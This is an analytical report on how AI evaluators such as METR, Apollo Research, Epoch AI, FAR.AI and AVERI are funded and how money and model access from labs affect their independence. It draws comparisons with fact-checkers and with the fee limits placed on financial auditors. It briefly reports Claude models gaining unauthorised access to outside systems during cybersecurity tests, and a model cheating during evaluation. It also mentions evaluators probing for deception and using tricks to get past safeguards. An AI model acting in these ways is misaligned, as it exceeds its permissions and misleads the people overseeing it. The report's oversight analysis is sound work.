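
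Revenue concentration fell from 60% to 50% because the foundation's $80,000 is now half of a much smaller total. The measure is useful as a warning before a sponsor leaves, but a fall in it can be a sign that the checker has lost funding.

To continue indefinitely without new income, the organisation would have to cut its spending by 60%. If its work shrank in proportion, its fragility, the share of its work that would stop, would also be 60%. The true figure could be higher, since rent and accounting fees don't fall as quickly as the number of fact-checkers. A smaller cut of $5,000 a month, made from the first day, would reduce the monthly shortfall to $15,000 and let the organisation last nearly seven months instead of five.

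Reserves and notice make a large difference to how long the money lasts. The next table gives the months from the sponsor's announcement until the money runs out, again assuming the organisation makes no cuts and the sponsor pays in full during the notice period.

| Reserves | No notice | 3 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| $200,000 | 10 | 13 | 22 |

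For this organisation, each month of notice is worth the same as $20,000 in reserves. A small checker may find notice easier to get, since saving $60,000 might take years, while promising three months' notice costs the sponsor little unless it leaves. Adan and colleagues apply similar reasoning when they judge who controls an evaluator's resources. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, because the funder can't withdraw it at will, but they treat a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

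The formula counts all reserves as available, but donors often restrict what their money may pay for. If $40,000 of the $100,000 could only be spent on a climate project, the organisation could keep everything else running for three months rather than five. The formula also leaves out redundancy payments, and the directors may have to close the organisation before the account is empty.

Independence also depends on a checker's reserves and how much notice it gets before funding ends. A director whose organization can run for 22 months without its main sponsor can more easily publish something the sponsor will hate than one whose organization can run for only two months.

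### How concentrated fact-checkers' income was

The hypothetical organisation is a typical size for the field. In the IFCN's survey for 2025, about three-quarters of members had budgets under $500,000, and the largest group, 37.6%, had budgets between $100,001 and $500,000.

Its dependence on one sponsor is ordinary too. Of the 137 organisations that answered the revenue questions, 56.9% drew at least half their income from a single source, and 34.3% drew at least three-quarters. Only 10.9% drew no more than 24% from any one source. However, the survey lists "grants" as one source, so an organisation with grants from five foundations could have counted them together. The 56.9% may overstate how many organisations relied on one sponsor.

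The answers about Meta avoid this problem because they concern one company. Of the 85 organisations that answered, 37.7% said Meta provided more than half of their revenue, and 21.2% said it provided more than three-quarters. A fact-checker with three months' costs in reserve that lost 80% of its income would last less than four months without cutting spending. The IFCN's funding figures don't cover reserves or notice periods, so we can't tell how many members were in that position.

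Some indirect evidence suggests that concentrated income is only part of what makes a checker dependent. The IFCN let members call themselves "sustainable" if they had diversified revenue, multi-year commitments, or enough reserves to withstand disruption. 23% did so, twice the share that had no source providing more than 24% of their income. Some organisations with fairly concentrated income must therefore have considered themselves safe, presumably because of their reserves or long contracts, though they may also have been too optimistic.

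### The limits on auditors' fees

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, and their regulators limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client. Under the FRC's rules, a firm must resign if it expects the fees from a listed company, or another client of particular public interest, to regularly exceed 10% of its annual income. The limit for other clients is 15%. If fees from a listed client exceed 5%, the partner in charge must discuss the threat to independence with the client's audit committee. If fees from an unlisted client exceed 10%, an outsider must review the audit before the firm issues its report. The rules don't define "regularly", but ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, guidance from a British accountants' body, suggests that three years over the limit would count.

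IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the international board that sets ethical standards for accountants, is looser, with a level of 15% for public interest clients. After two consecutive years above that level, the firm must consider whether an outside review before it gives its opinion would reduce the threat to its independence enough, and after five years it must normally resign as the client's auditor. For other clients, the firm need only consider a review, and only after five years above 30%. The range from 10% to 30% suggests that regulators chose these levels by judgement, so an AI regulator need not treat any of them as a scientific threshold.

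The limits are meant to protect independence, but they also help a firm survive the loss of a client. A firm with three months' costs in reserve that loses a client worth 10% of its income can continue for 30 months without cuts. But only 3.5% of the Meta partners who answered the IFCN said that Meta provided less than 10% of their revenue.

AI evaluators would struggle to meet the limits because they have so few possible clients. A firm funded entirely by client fees needs at least ten clients to keep each one's share of its income at or below 10%, and at least seven to keep each share below 15%. These minimums assume that all clients pay the same. An evaluator paid equally by five labs would get 20% of its income from each.

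Resigning, the auditors' remedy, would make this worse. If the evaluator dropped one of the five labs, its dependence on each of the others would rise to 25%. The FRC's *Key changes to the revised Ethical Standard* (2024) records the same concern among small accounting firms, which feared that a recent tightening of the British rules would lead to a "downward spiral", in which giving up one client reduces a firm's income and pushes other clients over the limit. An accounting firm can look for new clients among many companies. British rules allow a new firm to exceed the 15% limit for up to two years, with an outside review, but an evaluator would still have only the same few labs to work for in its third year.

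An organisation's size also affects how dependent a contract makes it. A $300,000 contract is 3% of a $10 million income but 30% of a $1 million income. Many organisations that assess AI are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable, because of their size, to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess.

Brundage and colleagues accept that audit firms should avoid relying heavily on any one client, but they doubt that 10% or 15% of income is the right limit for AI and suggest that it may need to be higher. They add that an evaluator could stay under a limit more easily by also working for other AI companies or doing work other than auditing. Under a 10% limit, an evaluator with five labs as clients would need to get at least half its income elsewhere. A 30% limit would let it get all its income from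 four labs in equal shares, but each lab could then remove a quarter of that income.

An exception in the international code seems better suited to a field this small. A firm may stay beyond five years if there is a compelling public interest, such as a lack of alternative firms. A regulator or professional body must agree, and an outside accountant must review each audit before the firm gives its opinion. For AI, this would mean tolerating some concentration and paying a second evaluator to check the work. The second evaluator would have to be less dependent on the same lab, and such an evaluator may not exist.

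### Whether more sponsors are enough

The usual advice to a dependent checker is to find more sponsors. Suppose the invented fact-checker had five sponsors, each paying $80,000. Its revenue concentration would be 20% instead of 60%, and if one sponsor left, it could last 15 months instead of five.

Suppose also that each sponsor has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that three or more leave in the same year is less than 1%. But if three of them would all leave after the same political change, and that change has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of losing all three is 10%. The organisation would lose $240,000 and have five months left, the same as if it had depended on one sponsor for 60% of its funding.

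Fact-checkers experienced something like this in 2025, when Meta and the American government withdrew funding and TikTok's contribution appeared to shrink. In the IFCN's survey, 18.2% of members said they had lost a partnership or funding agreement with a technology platform that year. These losses may have had different causes, since nobody has shown that TikTok acted for Meta's reasons, but a fact-checker that relied on all three funders had little protection.

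Not every fact-checker lost money, however. The share of IFCN members with budgets of at least $1 million rose from 11.3% to 17% during the year, and 23.4% of members added full-time staff. Some of them may have had sponsors that were less exposed to American politics. The claim that diversification protected fact-checkers in 2025 is plausible but untested. A test would compare staff cuts among members with no source above 24% of their income with cuts among those that relied on one source for three-quarters of it. The IFCN asked about both staff cuts and funding sources but did not report this comparison.

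Adding sponsors also takes work, and may bring little security if each commits only briefly. IrokoBench, another of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, got its computing from five sources. Each had a time limit and required a separate application, and the project had secured no computing beyond its current work.

Since December 2024, British audit rules have addressed one version of this problem by requiring auditors to add together the fees from all clients with the same owner or controlling party, even if the companies don't belong to one corporate group. The FRC (2023) proposed the rule, and *Elevating ethical standards* (Penny, 2024) explains that a person who controls several companies could dismiss the auditor from all of them at once. The rule doesn't cover clients with different owners that have the same reason to stop paying. Separately owned labs might all stop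 paying evaluators after a change in the law or a fall in AI share prices. The fall in share prices might also force a foundation whose wealth was in AI shares to cut its grants in the same month.

Having several sponsors can still protect a checker's independence even when it doesn't protect its survival. A sponsor offended by a finding could take away 20% of the five-sponsor organisation's income, compared with 60% in the original example. A political change that drives away three sponsors would do so whatever the organisation had published. Having several sponsors protects independence less if they are likely to object to the same findings, as several labs might if an evaluator criticised a safety method they all used.

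A director could therefore extend the auditors' method from common owners to common reasons for leaving, by grouping sponsors likely to leave together and treating each group as one sponsor when calculating concentration and months of survival. The organisation with five equal sponsors, three of them linked, then has a concentration of 60%. Replacing one of the linked sponsors with an unconnected one would reduce it to 40%.

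## How AI evaluators are paid in 2026

An AI evaluator funded by fees from labs will depend heavily on each lab, because there are so few. It can avoid this by refusing their money and relying on donations, or it can charge them and adopt rules to limit the harm. By 2026 evaluators had tried both approaches and several mixtures of them, and some had published their rules in enough detail to compare.

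### METR's refusal of lab money

The non-profit METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, says it is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's website names these supporters without giving amounts, so the list doesn't show how much METR relies on the largest.

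METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading labs. That wording would cover money an employee has already placed in a charitable fund but can still direct.

METR's policy on donations used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for funding, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. A reply mentions the Audacious money as a success of the previous year, which dates the exchange to 2025. METR therefore tightened the rule at some point between then and late 2026.

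*Why donate?* gives no reason for the change. One likely reason is that METR's work had moved closer to auditing. It had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's own models, and in October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access employees have. Lab employees often own shares in their company, so their gifts come partly from the company's success, and a harsh review could reduce their wealth. Former employees who kept their shares would have much the same financial interest.

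METR accepts free tokens, the units in which labs measure and sell the use of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided model access and tokens, in an amount METR calls significant. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A lab that wants an outside test has to let the evaluator run its model, so tokens for that purpose are hard to see as a gift. Those used for general engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. An evaluator could show how much this support matters by publishing the list-price value of its free tokens alongside its cash income.

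Refusing lab money also makes it harder to hire staff. Barnes explained that METR competes with labs for the same researchers and that its fundraising limits how many it can hire, especially as pay at the labs climbs. A donor-funded evaluator may therefore be free to criticise a lab but have too few people to check much of what the lab does.

Some critics think METR is too close to the labs even without their money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR "is not meaningfully independent" of Anthropic, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally count as conflicted after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

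These ties are a real risk that no rule about donations addresses. They are also common in a field this small, and METR disclosed them itself. METR's findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol are some evidence that it can publish results a lab would dislike, but OpenAI made that model, and Gyges's complaint concerns Anthropic.

### Apollo Research's market rate

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who use or train them, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses jobs where payment depends on the result. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in such an organisation take no part in evaluating its models.

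Apollo's rule that its fee can't depend on its results removes the most direct conflict of interest. If a lab has agreed to pay $300,000 whatever Apollo finds, Apollo loses nothing on that contract by reporting that a model is dangerous. It could still lose the next contract to a more lenient rival, as rating agencies could before 2008. Apollo's rules don't remove that pressure, and it is hard to see how any evaluator's own rules could while labs choose whom to hire.

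In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving the non-profit sector to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led the new company's first investment round. Philanthropy still pays for some of its governance work and research.

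Donors had helped to build Apollo before investors bought into it. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, had recommended a $2,178,700 grant for Apollo's general support, after also supporting it in June 2023. Apollo says it had warned foundations that it might one day become a company. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property the non-profit had created, and the new company paid the non-profit that amount.

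Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts about AI. If the board grows to six seats, two will be for mission directors. The other directors could outvote them in either case, but the arrangement guarantees that someone on the board has a duty to object.

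Apollo's plan to sell software may matter more than its investors. It is building tools that monitor AI coding agents and intends to sell them first to companies that lead in developing or using such agents. Some of these could be labs whose models it also evaluates. Apollo's published norms bar side grants and investments from such labs but don't mention product sales. A lab that spent $200,000 on an evaluation and $2 million on monitoring software could put pressure on the evaluators without changing the evaluation contract. Apollo says the product team is a separate arm, which should help, but the same shareholders own both arms.

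### Fees as normal practice or as a conflict

Apollo argues for charging because it wants evaluation to become a proper profession, modeled on larger, better-established industries in which people expect to pay for skilled work. Fees also grow with the workload, while donations may not. If labs release twice as many models, an evaluator that charges for each test can hire more testers, but one funded by grants has to persuade a foundation to double its support.

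Another argument for charging labs is fairness to donors. When METR tests a model without charging, its donors pay for a service that a very rich company could easily afford. Epoch AI and FAR.AI, non-profits that take some lab contracts, give this as their reason for charging. A donor who wants to reduce the danger from AI might reasonably prefer to fund work that no lab would pay for.

METR argues against lab money on the grounds that independent funding lets it choose the research it thinks most promising and helps keep its findings accurate. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), fears that the field as a whole will drift towards weak standards and money from audited companies, and he regards financial auditing as a warning. He has raised the possibility of pooled funding, or of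 a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

Much of the disagreement is about who chooses the evaluator. Apollo seems to accept that its arrangement is provisional, since it describes market payment as suitable until other mechanisms look promising. Brundage doesn't object to labs paying evaluators if they lose the power to choose them. While labs still choose, METR's refusal of payment looks like the stronger protection against pressure from them, because METR has no fee to lose. It is much less clear that donations could pay for all the testing that labs' models will need. Nobody has published a comparison of findings from paid and unpaid evaluators on the same models, so it is unknown whether fees have biased results.

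### FAR.AI's cap and Accenture's size

FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, tries to get some of the benefit of charging developers while limiting its dependence on them. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, says that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical but caps their share of its revenue at 10% a year. Money from charities acting on a developer's behalf counts towards the cap.

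FAR.AI's limit is much stricter than the 10% limit for auditors of listed British companies, which applies to each client separately. FAR.AI counts all AI developers together, as if they were one linked sponsor, so it would lose at most a tenth of its income if every lab stopped paying at once.

The cap also limits how much paid work FAR.AI can do. To earn $3 million a year from labs, it would need at least $27 million from other sources. Its lab work can therefore grow only as fast as its other income, most of which probably has to come from donors. FAR.AI has succeeded in raising money from donors so far. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments from several funders and presents their variety as protection against changes in the funding climate.

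A limit on revenue does not guarantee that the public sees the results. FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models. It keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this. It also refuses agreements that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. FAR.AI will hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to spare a company embarrassment in front of its competitors.

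Some commercial evaluators are so large that a lab's fee would hardly matter to them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, a consulting company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, as one of its evaluators, along with METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet almost any limit on the share of its revenue that comes from one lab. But a consulting company may also hope to sell other services to the lab, or to help the lab's customers use its models, and a cap that applied only to evaluation fees would not cover that business, which could be worth far more than the evaluation.

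### Epoch AI's list of donations

Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks trends in AI and runs benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Unlike most evaluators, it publishes how much its larger donors have given. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, grouped by year of award, and gives the amounts for all but one.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
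|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | none listed | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,111,123 | $100,000 | 98.6% |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | $80,000 | 98.1% |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86.1% |
| 2026 | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 97.6% |
| Total | $47,845,707 | $2,211,000 | 95.6% |

Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of roughly $50.1 million in funding, or about 95%. One grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for almost half the total, but leaving out everything from that month would only reduce Coefficient Giving's share to about 93%.

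These figures only approximate how concentrated Epoch's revenue is. They exclude small gifts, contract payments, and a December 2025 Schmidt Sciences grant whose amount Epoch doesn't give. However, the missing income would have to total nearly $10 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to 80%, and more than $45 million to bring it down to half. The table also records awards by date, and a single award may pay for several years of work.

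By this measure, Epoch's funding is more concentrated than that of most of the fact-checkers was. Only about a fifth of Meta's partners in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey got more than three-quarters of their revenue from Meta. Epoch resembles the fact-checkers more in its financial vulnerability than in the risk to its independence. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI, Epoch would probably have to stop most of its work unless it found another funder. But Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a lab would to object to a model's low score. It could still influence which questions Epoch studies, since some of its grants are for particular projects, such as $2.74 million for tracking data centres.

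The size of Epoch's latest grant may offer it some protection. Coefficient Giving made its main general grants to Epoch in April 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and October 2026, and the last is almost three times as large as the one before. Either Epoch plans to grow quickly or the money has to last longer than a year. If the money is meant to last longer, Epoch would have more time to adjust if Coefficient Giving decided not to renew its funding.

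Epoch also has contracts with the companies whose models it tests. It lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic and several projects for OpenAI, but doesn't say what any of them paid. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and that one of its criteria for accepting a partner is full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

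Epoch also has a more unusual policy of investing some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge if AI grows faster than expected. But if AI shares fell sharply, Epoch's reserves would shrink when labs might also be cutting their contracts. The policy also gives Epoch, which reports on AI progress, a modest financial interest in that progress. Apollo can take an employee who owns shares off an evaluation, but this remedy isn't available when the organisation itself owns the shares.

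### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch's best-known conflict with its critics was over its contract with OpenAI for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version, and OpenAI agreed to pay for it.

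OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the FrontierMath math benchmark and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for this permission before the benchmark's launch in November and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's results in December. The public therefore learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark at about the same time as it learned that o3 had set a record on it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes.

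The objections peaked in January 2025, when a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that contributors had not known about the funding. The contractor believed most of them had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. On 21 January, Meyer (2025) brought the complaint to a wider audience in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

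The critics had two grievances. The first was that some mathematicians had written problems without knowing that a lab would own them, and might otherwise have refused. Epoch was more to blame for this than OpenAI, because by Epoch's own account the contract would have allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The second grievance was about OpenAI's score. A lab that has the questions and answers could train a model on them, or could try several versions of a model and keep the one that scored best. Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The critics had no evidence that OpenAI had cheated, but a verbal agreement doesn't prove that it hadn't, so people still had to trust OpenAI about its score, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

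Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and changed several practices:

- For a set of 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so that Epoch could test models on answers no developer had seen.
- Contributors would be able to learn about industry funding and access to data before they took part.
- Epoch would publicly disclose who sponsored a benchmark and who could see its contents, without waiting for someone to ask.

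These changes deal well with secrecy but less well with OpenAI's control. OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, though this would be slow and expensive. It also owned the problems it had commissioned, and Epoch could not share them without OpenAI's written permission. Another evaluator would therefore have needed OpenAI's consent to repeat Epoch's tests.

Epoch kept taking lab money after the dispute, but it also had other funders. Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, and Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot of a successor made up of unsolved problems. OpenAI remained a partner, and Epoch's list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and work on a tool to check answers to the unsolved problems. The public can now see that OpenAI is involved, but not how much it pays.

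A strict ban on lab money, like METR's, would have prevented the dispute, but it might also have prevented or delayed the benchmark, since Epoch had looked for other funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Most of the harm came from specific contract terms, especially the clause that let OpenAI decide when the public could learn of its role. An evaluator could accept a lab's money but refuse such a clause.

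### AVERI's mixture of rules

AVERI is a non-profit think tank that promotes outside audits of AI labs and helps to develop standards for them. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover 14 staff for two years. At the planned budget of $6.5 million a year, the money already raised would have lasted about 14 months.

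AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI companies. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees value in audits that check whether companies meet those standards. Its interest is partly commercial, but as an insurer it probably wants audits to be accurate.

AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It has also accepted gifts from current and former non-executive lab employees, whom Brundage described as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. METR had a similar policy in 2025 but no longer accepts gifts from current employees. Brundage's point is reasonable, since people who fund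 audits of their own employer are unlikely to want a lenient report. AVERI also had less need for a strict rule when it launched, because it did not intend to conduct audits itself.

It has since come closer to doing so. In August 2026 AVERI published an account of a pilot in which it tested one of Google's smaller models on questions Google could not see. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. Google received a confidential report, and the public received a description of the method but no safety score. The pilot was a trial of the technology, so the lack of a score isn't a sign of pressure. But it shows that unpaid work can stay confidential too, so someone judging an evaluator's independence would want to know its publication rights as well as its income.

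### Donors with an interest in AI

Relying on donations protects an evaluator from labs' influence only if the donors are independent of labs. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard for independent evaluations. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the present system, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An investor in a lab could use a charitable foundation to fund the organisation that tests the lab's models, and that organisation could still truthfully say that it takes no money from labs.

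Bak-Coleman also points out that the standard's check on employment misses pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab next year has a reason to please it that won't appear in anyone's accounts. Bak-Coleman's main illustration of these gaps is invented, so it shows what the standard would permit rather than what any evaluator has done. Foundations could close the gap concerning donors fairly easily by publishing their holdings in AI companies, and those of their main donors, whenever they make a grant to an evaluator.

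Donors can also make an evaluator a political target. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A politician who distrusts the movement may dismiss an evaluator's findings regardless of who made the model.

The evaluators share donors. Coefficient Giving has supported Epoch AI and AVERI, and it supported Apollo before changing its own name. METR and Epoch both list Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes and recommends grants, among their funders. The investor Geoff Ralston has given to METR and AVERI. If one of the larger funders changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose money at once, even though each had made its own decision about lab fees.

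| | Who pays | Largest payer's share | Money from labs | Credits from labs | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Many donors, plus a small government contract | Unknown | None; also bars gifts from lab employees | Significant free tokens | Non-profit |
| Apollo Research | Clients, investors and some philanthropy | Unknown | Yes, at market rates | Unknown | Public benefit corporation |
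| Epoch AI | Mostly Coefficient Giving, plus contracts | About 96% of listed donations; share of all income unknown | Yes, under contracts of undisclosed value | Unknown | Non-profit |
| AVERI | Foundations, individuals and an insurer | Unknown | None from labs or their executives; accepts gifts from other employees | Yes, from six companies | Non-profit |
| FAR.AI | Donors and consulting clients | Unknown | Yes, up to 10% of revenue from all developers combined | Unknown | Non-profit |

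## Access to models as a second dependence

METR takes no money from labs, but it needs their permission for most of its work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of specific models since March 2023, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download and run. METR also occasionally tests a released model without involving its developer.

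### What only a lab can give

An evaluator may want six things from a lab, and each has a poorer substitute.

| What the lab grants | Why an evaluator wants it | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | To find a danger before anyone relies on the model | The released model, perhaps months later |
| Versions without safeguards | To see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Tricks for getting past the safeguards, which may fail or break the lab's terms |
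| Raw chain of thought | To see whether the model planned to cheat or suspected a test | The model's actions, and any summary of its reasoning that the product shows |
| Internal documents | To learn how the lab uses its models and what it knows about their faults | Published reports |
| Staff time | To find out what the documents mean and whether an odd result is a mistake | Public statements and former employees |
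| Free usage | To run more tests | Usage at the list price |

A donor could pay for the last of these but could not supply the other five.

A lab can also limit an evaluator's access without refusing it. Before publishing its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. If Anthropic had answered only five of those questions, it would still have been cooperating, and outsiders would have had trouble telling the difference. A lab could similarly give an evaluator a model three days before launch instead of three weeks.

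Labs also benefit from giving evaluators access. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The next month, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in some that its first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outside check was enough to uncover it, which gives labs a reason of their own to let evaluators in, though they may value the discovery more than the publicity.

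### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then published a joint report in May. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

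METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms:

- No company had the right to approve the joint report. METR sent them all a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request, and made minor edits in response to comments.
- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR drew attention to a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
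- A company could leave without public mention at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.

The first term improved on arrangements in which companies had to approve METR's reports, but it did not become the norm immediately. A month later, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The silent exit seems to us the weakest of the three terms. Suppose a fifth company had joined, received a private report with an alarming finding and then left. Readers would have seen a study of four companies and had no reason to suspect a fifth. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published report could look the same if it had. If companies can leave a risk study after seeing their results, the study will tend to make the industry look safer than it is. METR might reply that without this option it would have had fewer than four companies, which is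 a fair defence for a first attempt with no established template.

METR also said that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It led to the silent exit and to a "relatively high bar" for deciding which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions.

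Any careful checker would drop a claim it couldn't defend. Avoiding comparisons is harder to excuse, because a legislator or a customer would want to know which of the four companies was the least safe. METR had no fee to protect, so this is fairly direct evidence that access can limit independence even without payment. METR disclosed all of this voluntarily, and an evaluator that said nothing about its relationships might have made larger concessions.

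One reader commented under the report's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted when it announced its own arrangements in October. Those companies now need an evaluator, but they can still choose one more accommodating than METR.

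### What the public learned about Anthropic

METR published three more assessments of Anthropic that autumn, under two sets of terms. For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of a report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

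In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic didn't block this criticism, which is some evidence that a lab with a veto won't always use it.

The public version of Anthropic's report lacked some examples that the reviewers had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this and said the examples had left them with a lower opinion of one of Anthropic's safeguards than the public evidence would support. Readers therefore knew that the missing examples counted against the safeguard, but they could not judge the examples for themselves.

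The terms had changed by 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

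These disclosures are much more systematic than they were a year earlier. When a reader asked in 2025 about redactions in METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed them in an online comment. The redacted material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
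| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact facts about itself, or leave silently | Some details disappeared without a note |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Withhold approval of the report | METR changed no conclusions |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Veto or redact the review | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Assessment of AI research speed, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

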